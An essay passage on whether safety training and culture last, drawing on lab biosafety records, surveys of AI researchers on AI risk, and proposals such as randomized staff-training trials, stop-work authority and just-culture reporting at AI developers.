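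Official records confirm that accidents happen in high-security laboratories, but they are of little use for judging training. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins reported 727 losses or possible releases to the federal government, and 11 staff infections. Laboratories have to recognise an incident before they can report it, and a careful laboratory may report more than a careless one. The totals also don't show how often staff skipped precautions at different times after their courses, which researchers would need to know to measure how training fades.

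### Changing AI researchers' minds

In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at leading machine-learning conferences, about their views and discussed arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Five to six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up survey said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work.

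An hour of conversation seems to have had more effect on some researchers' beliefs than compulsory courses had on construction workers. But Gates's study had no comparison group, and participants may have wanted to please an interviewer they had met. The fall from 51% to 15% also resembles the gap in workplace training between what people learn and what they do.

Who explains the risks, and how, may also matter. When Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to read or watch several introductions to AI risk, the researchers tended to prefer material written for people in their own field to more philosophical arguments. A developer could therefore ask respected capability researchers to explain the dangers, using failures from the company's own models. However, the study did not measure whether the material made the participants more careful.

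No frontier developer appears to have published an evaluation of a safety training or culture programme for its own staff. Developers have described changing their rules and moving engineers to security work, but this does not show whether employees now notice more problems or are more willing to stop work.

A developer could test this fairly cheaply. It could choose at random which employees take a practical course first, then plant a few harmless faults in everyone's test results over the next six months and count how many each group reports. If the course had an effect of 0.61 standard deviations, which Bisbey and colleagues found for the use of training at work, a trial with about 90 employees would have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of 0.25, like the one on voluntary acts, would require about 500. Anthropic and OpenAI each have thousands of staff, so either could run the larger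 trial. Employees who knew about the faults would have to keep them secret, and the company would have to ensure that nobody released a model on the basis of a false result.

### What makes training last

Training is more likely to have a lasting effect if staff find the rules credible. People in biology told Arnold that some of their rules were too strict, such as washing for 15 minutes after getting something on their hands. They also said workers thought the rules existed mainly to protect the institution from blame. He suggested separating the essential rules from the rest. A developer could cite a known failure alongside each essential rule. Capability researchers should help write the rules, because they know which steps add work without adding safety.

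Leaders also have to accept the delays that the training will cause. A course on when to stop a run won't convince anyone if the first person to stop one gets a bad performance review. Christian and colleagues found that safety climate was almost as strongly linked to safe behaviour as workers' knowledge and motivation. Programmes that try to improve the climate, for example by training managers to talk about safety, had modest effects in the studies that Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed, at least in the short term.

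Some industries make the leaders' commitment explicit with a stop-work authority, which lets any employee halt work she considers unsafe. A reader of Arnold's post proposed the same for AI companies. Arnold called it his dream, but thought they were several steps away from it. Stopping a large training run is expensive, so a developer might let any employee pause one for a few hours while a small group of experts reviews her evidence. The right would mean little if managers made people regret using it, so the company should thank those who stop work in good faith, even when they are wrong.

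People who report their own mistakes need similar protection. In what Weick and Sutcliffe call a just culture, an organisation defines unacceptable behaviour in advance and doesn't punish honest errors. US aviation has had a version of this since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A developer that offered the same protection should expect recorded incidents to rise at first, because staff would report problems they used to hide.
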